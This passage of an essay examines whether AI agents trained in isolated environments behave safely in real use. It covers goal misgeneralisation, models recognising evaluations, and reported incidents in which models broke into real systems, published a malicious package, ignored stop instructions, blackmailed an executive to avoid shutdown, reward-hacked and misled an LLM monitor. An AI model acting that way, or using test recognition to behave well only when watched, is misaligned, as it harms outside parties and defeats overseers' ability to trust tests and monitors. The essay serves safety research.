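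For frontier models, the developers' case still seems stronger. An agent that is clumsy on live websites can improve later, under closer supervision and with a better understanding of its behaviour, but one that breaks into a hospital's computers during training harms people who never agreed to the experiment. The case is weaker for a weak agent that only fills in parking forms. A test account with a £60 spending limit, set up with the town's permission, would work like a small controlled lab and would reveal the duplicate payment on the first day.

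Outsiders also can do little to check whether the isolation works. In its November post, OpenAI says its own Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has disclosed no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many interventions followed false alerts.

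The number of false alerts matters because real breaches should be rare. Suppose 1 episode in 100,000 contains a real escape attempt, and the monitors flag 99% of those episodes and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million episodes, they would flag about 10 real attempts and 1,000 harmless episodes. Staff who spent half an hour on each alert would need about 500 hours, and they might start dismissing alerts too quickly. OpenAI's automated investigators should reduce this load, but we can't tell by how much without measured error rates.

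OpenAI accepts that outsiders should have some role. Its *Safety Systems*, an index of its safety research and announcements, lists a post on priorities for independent assessments throughout training, evaluation and deployment. These assessments would be most informative if the assessors could choose their own attacks, see the monitors' complete records and publish the flaws they found after the company had fixed them. The assessors would also need their own secure facilities, as AISI's experience shows.

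## Whether safe behaviour learned in training persists in use

An agent trained behind a reliable barrier, on accurate copies of real websites, can still behave differently on a live one. Premise 4 of the argument for learning away from the world is that the agent will act in the world as it did in training.

The agent that renews parking permits could fail in three ways. If the town has redesigned its form, the agent may lack the skill to find the payment button on the new page. It may find the button but press it for a resident who only asked what a permit costs, because every practice task ended with a payment and it learned to reach the confirmation page instead of doing what the resident wanted. Or it may have learned to ask before spending money only when the customer has a name like "Test User", as all the practice customers did, in which case it will spend real residents' money without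 asking.

Engineers can tell these failures apart by changing one thing at a time on a practice site. If the agent gets stuck on a copy of the new form, it lacks the skill. If it pays when a practice customer only asks for the price, it has learned the wrong goal. If it stops asking permission once the engineers replace "Test User" with an ordinary name, its good behaviour depended on recognising the setting. Missing skills come largely from the reality gap and too little data. The other two failures can occur even in a fully competent agent.

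### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep their abilities in a new setting but pursue a goal other than the one their designers rewarded. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

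The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points on every training level, so the reward favoured neither goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, for instance because it depends on simpler visual features. More training of the same kind doesn't help. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports the same failure in an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the end.

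"Goal" here describes an agent's behaviour without implying that it has wishes or plans. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using two statistical models, one of agents that pursue some reward and one of arbitrary policies. It occurs when a policy earns little reward in the new setting but its actions there are, on average, more probable under the first model than the second. Langosco and colleagues consider this more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one causes only accidents.

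A little variety in training can help a lot. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in tests. Always running right would lose an agent at most 2% of its total reward because of those levels, or 0.2 points per level on average, but that was enough to change what agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

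Other cases were harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then varied the cheese's position over a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

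Designers can add variety only where they realise that two goals have coincided. For the permit agent, they would have to include customers who ask about the price and don't want to pay. In safety training, the two goals may be "do no harm" and "do nothing that a grader would mark as harm", which are much harder to separate than a coin and a wall.

### From safe answers to safe actions

In conversation, a language model can learn to refuse requests to break into a computer. As an agent, it may have to hold back when nobody has mentioned a break-in but one would help it finish its task, and it has to do so many times in a row. A model that respects its limits in 99.9% of decisions would look almost perfect in a test of single questions. But if the decisions were independent, its chance of completing a task of 1,881 actions without crossing a limit would be 0.999^1,881, or about 15%.

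In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The researchers replayed parts of one run and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer.

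Anthropic noted in July that the models in the first three of its incidents had received their normal safety training. They ran without the separate classifiers that usually block misuse, so the incidents are fairly direct evidence that the training was not enough.

The problem also appeared in simulation in 2025, when Anthropic gave models the role of an agent inside an invented company. Claude Opus 4 found emails suggesting that it would be shut down and others revealing an executive's affair, which it threatened to expose. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and other insider-style misconduct in as many as 96% of tests. In a summary partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reported that models from every major developer it tested showed at least some willingness to do such things. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe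 four further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

Good behaviour in one kind of agentic task doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. In September, Anthropic tested eight models on two sets of simulated tasks. In software tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its restricted environment, Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape and Claude Sonnet 5 tried in 26% of runs. In hacking exercises with no permitted solution, Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of runs and Sonnet 5 in 12%. Mythos 5.1 was the safer of the two in the first set but not in the second, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because the two sets counted different actions.

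In October, Anthropic disclosed milder incidents on live websites. In one, a model submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. In another, a model sent a police tip form containing invented information. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company found such behaviour in its internal use of Claude as well as in tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic is extending its alignment training beyond coding to web search and computer use. The company evidently doesn't expect safety training on coding tasks to be enough for an agent that fills in forms. It has published no figures on how much of the coding training carried over.

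Some safe behaviour learned in training probably persists in use. Anthropic found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced one kind of bad reasoning in scenarios it had kept out of training. Unsafe behaviour can persist too. The company deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the task instead of doing the task. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did.

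### If an agent can recognise a test

All of these results come from watching models in tests or training, which raises a more general worry. It rests on three claims:

1. Tests and training contain some sign that is missing in real use.
2. The policy can detect this sign.
3. The policy behaves more safely when it detects the sign.

If all three are true, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour in use. More training won't necessarily fix this. The rules "always ask before paying" and "ask before paying if the customer is called Test User" earn the same reward on a practice site where every customer has that name. As with the coin, which rule the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn.

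The size of the problem depends on how often the agent recognises a test. Suppose it passes 3,000 tests without causing harm. If it treats tests and real tasks alike, a harm rate above 3/3,000, or 0.1%, is implausible. But if it recognises 81% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 19%, about 570 tests, could have revealed harm. A harm rate as high as 3/570, or 0.53%, then remains plausible whenever the agent doesn't think it is being tested. If it also mistakes 19% of real tasks for tests and behaves well on those, its overall harm rate in use could be as high as 0.81 × 0.53%, or about 0.43%, roughly four times the 0.1% limit calculated from all 3,000 tests.

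If an agent can recognise nearly every test, a clean test record is almost no evidence that it will behave safely in use. An agent that recognised 99.9% of tests and did harm whenever it failed to recognise one would have a 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well twelve models tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and chats that users had shared. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the transcript probably came from a benchmark or from a live product. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

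They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. If the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 means sorting about 81% of each correctly, as in the example above, and an AUROC of 0.76 means sorting about 69% correctly.

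The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Stronger models have come out since, so recognition may well be better now.

An earlier benchmark by Needham and others, from 2025, used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the nine models tested reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on agentic transcripts. The high agentic score is a problem for safety testing because agentic tests are the ones used to check for harmful actions. The two benchmarks contain different transcripts, so comparing their overall scores doesn't show how much models have improved.

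Part of the apparent recognition in these scores is a reaction to writing style. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts came from which model had written them, and all the models they asked rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use. Public transcripts also differ from the private traffic of any one company. A model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice on their own. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test.

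Researchers can also look inside the network. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in internal activations across the pairs to get a direction inside the network, then measured how far new prompts lay along it. At each model's best layer, this measurement separated ordinary user requests from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7.

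The models hardly ever mentioned this distinction. Heidari and colleagues gave each one 1,000 questions from the honesty test, three times each, and had another language model check the responses for signs of test awareness. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The internal measurement also didn't predict which prompts would produce a comment about being tested. The rank correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was no higher than a random direction would give.

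Other models comment on being tested much more often. Li and colleagues cite two examples. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. The difference may be due to the tests as much as the models, since an elaborate scenario about a company is more suspicious than a short factual question. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

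A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Counting the runs in which the output does mention it gives only a lower limit on how often the model recognises tests.

### What recognition does to behaviour

Claim 3, that recognition changes behaviour, needs separate evidence. Researchers can test it by steering, which means adding a multiple of a chosen direction to the network's activations while it generates text. If the direction represents "this is a test", subtracting it should make the model act more as it would in real use. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or removing such internal signals changed safety-relevant behaviour.

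Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, combined steering with the simpler step of removing telltale features from the prompt. They tested the combination on 200 prompts that small open models strongly associated with testing. On average, it flipped the models' behaviour on 70.58% of the prompts, more than either step alone. They chose prompts that were easy to recognise, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary tests. Steering can also change behaviour just by damaging the model. Heidari and colleagues found that one of their models returned empty responses at certain steering strengths.

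A model that recognises a test may behave better because it thinks it is being graded, or worse because it thinks the situation isn't real and the consequences don't matter. The same suspicious detail can suggest both. This makes the blackmail results hard to interpret. The 96% figure is too high as an estimate for a real company if some models threatened the executive because the story looked invented, and the rates for other models are too low if they held back because they suspected a test.

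Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises provide some evidence of the harmful effect. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in its written reasoning. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but explained away the people as bots or actors. No harmful run contained a statement that both were real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only when they described the environment as a simulation.

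Belief that the setting was unreal was correlated with harm, but this doesn't prove that the belief caused it. A model about to do something harmful may generate a reason to call it harmless. The exercises were also in fact simulated, so models that described them that way were correct, which makes their behaviour hard to judge.

### Mistaking the world for an exercise

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as a test. When Anthropic first reported its incidents in July, it said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company withdrew at least the simple form of that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

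In the most serious case, Mythos 5 was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 outside systems installed the package. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

In one of several tests of that explanation, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs only three times, in about 1% of its actions, and in at least one case it immediately changed its mind. The model could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of the task.

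The researchers then replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It completely abandoned its original route only when a line in the output stated that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

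Anthropic's account supports only part of the "honest mistake" explanation. Mythos 5 described a real system as an exercise, and a clear correction stopped the original plan. But Mythos 5 did not become more careful as the evidence mounted, as a model that was simply mistaken should have.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Permission affected the model's behaviour much more than whether the target was real. When the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old, the model still acted against it in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A banner forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero.

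A third, unreleased model spent a long time checking whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped the attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, however, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts, so the good outcome in the original run may have been luck.

Training away from the real world might encourage this kind of mistake. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. Most of these episodes were computer-use tasks with fake websites or applications, and some of the tasks had no working solution because of design flaws. If the model earned reward in such episodes, it could have learned that bad behaviour is acceptable on fake sites, which would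 be dangerous if it mistook a real site for a fake one.

Anthropic hasn't shown that this caused the incident. It found no single root cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on. But the possibility matters to anyone who trains agents on copied websites, because those agents will have trained only in environments where nothing was real.

The mistake can also mislead the people or programs monitoring the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to treat them as having no real consequences. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

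### Recognition is not proof of deceit

Showing that a model is deceiving its testers requires much more evidence than showing that it recognises a test, even if it behaves better in the test. Heidari and colleagues found that even the base versions of two models, which had learned only to predict text, distinguished tests from ordinary use. The distinction became clearer after the models trained on example conversations, then stayed about the same. Text from the internet contains plenty of exam questions and casual requests, so a model can learn to tell them apart without any motive for doing so.

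Different behaviour in training and in use does not prove deceit either. The CoinRun agent had no concept of training or testing and ran to the end of the level in both. The permit agent that asks permission only from "Test User" may be following a pattern that happened to earn reward. To show an intent to deceive, researchers would need evidence that the model behaves well in order to pass the test and act differently afterwards. For example, the model might state such a plan in its reasoning, or start looking for new signs of testing as soon as engineers removed the old ones.

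Li and colleagues distinguish the ability to recognise a test from the tendency to think about it and act on it, and they measure only the ability. Anthropic reports no attempts by any of its models to conceal what they had done, and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when told that its answer would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise. Its answers to follow-up questions also contradicted one another, so they can't all have been honest. Anthropic treats the effect of privacy as a sign of bias, and the effect is too small to establish that the model had a plan.

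The recognition argument holds whether or not the agent means to deceive, because a habit tied to a cue makes a test just as misleading as a deliberate trick. The remedy does depend on intent. Removing the cue or training without it may be enough to fix a habit, as placing the coins at random was in CoinRun, but an agent that is hiding a plan has a reason to find whatever cue remains.

### Can better tests solve the problem?

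More realistic tests surely give agents fewer crude cues that they are being tested. Developers can replace "Test User" with plausible names, use working copies of real software and avoid contrived dilemmas. But Singh and Chaudhary found that while smaller models relied on the format of a prompt, larger ones often reasoned about the situation as a whole, which is harder to disguise. Anthropic also struggled to build convincing exercises. Language models write the messages in them, and an agent can notice that.

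Greater realism also has a drawback, because it gives an agent less reason to conclude that a real system is real. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees a detail that is 100 times as common in the real world. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is in the real world rises from 1% to about 50%. If developers improve their simulations until the detail is only twice as common in the real world, the same observation raises the probability to only about 2%.

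For this reason, it seems better to train agents to stay within what the operator has authorised, whether or not the target looks real, than to train them to be careful only when they think it is real. The permit agent should ask before paying on any website, including an obvious copy. An agent that follows this rule is safe even if it mistakes real use for an exercise, and developers can train it in simulations without fooling it. Opus 4.7's response to the operator's note suggests that models can already follow explicit limits on what they may access, but Mythos 5's response to the reminder shows that they may not keep following them.

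Another option is to build tests from real usage. Li and colleagues examined a version that takes a real conversation, removes the last response and has the model under test write a new one. They found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. This is a problem mainly when the conversations come from different models, and they recommend using transcripts from the same family as the model under test. Agents are harder to test this way, because once an agent departs from the transcript, testers have to simulate what happens next.

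OpenAI has turned failures from its own internal use into tests. It paused access to a model that could work on its own for long periods, after the model had got round restrictions in ways that existing tests had missed. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company says that improving on tests of this kind led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures. Because these tests replay situations that actually occurred, they are realistic but can't cover a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

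Developers have access to their own models' internals, so they can also suppress a model's sense of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. A large increase in harmful behaviour would be strong evidence that the ordinary test was misleading, provided the model otherwise still worked normally. Finding no increase would be only mildly reassuring, because the researchers might have suppressed the wrong signal. Heidari and colleagues made models comment more on being tested by steering them towards the test-like side. Steering them the other way had no consistent effect, partly because the models rarely made such comments anyway. Developers can therefore use the method to find problems, but not yet to rule them out.

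OpenAI concludes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, and that developers should follow testing with limited, monitored deployment. Such deployment removes the difference between test and use because the agent is doing real work for real people, but its first unexpected mistake can then have real consequences.
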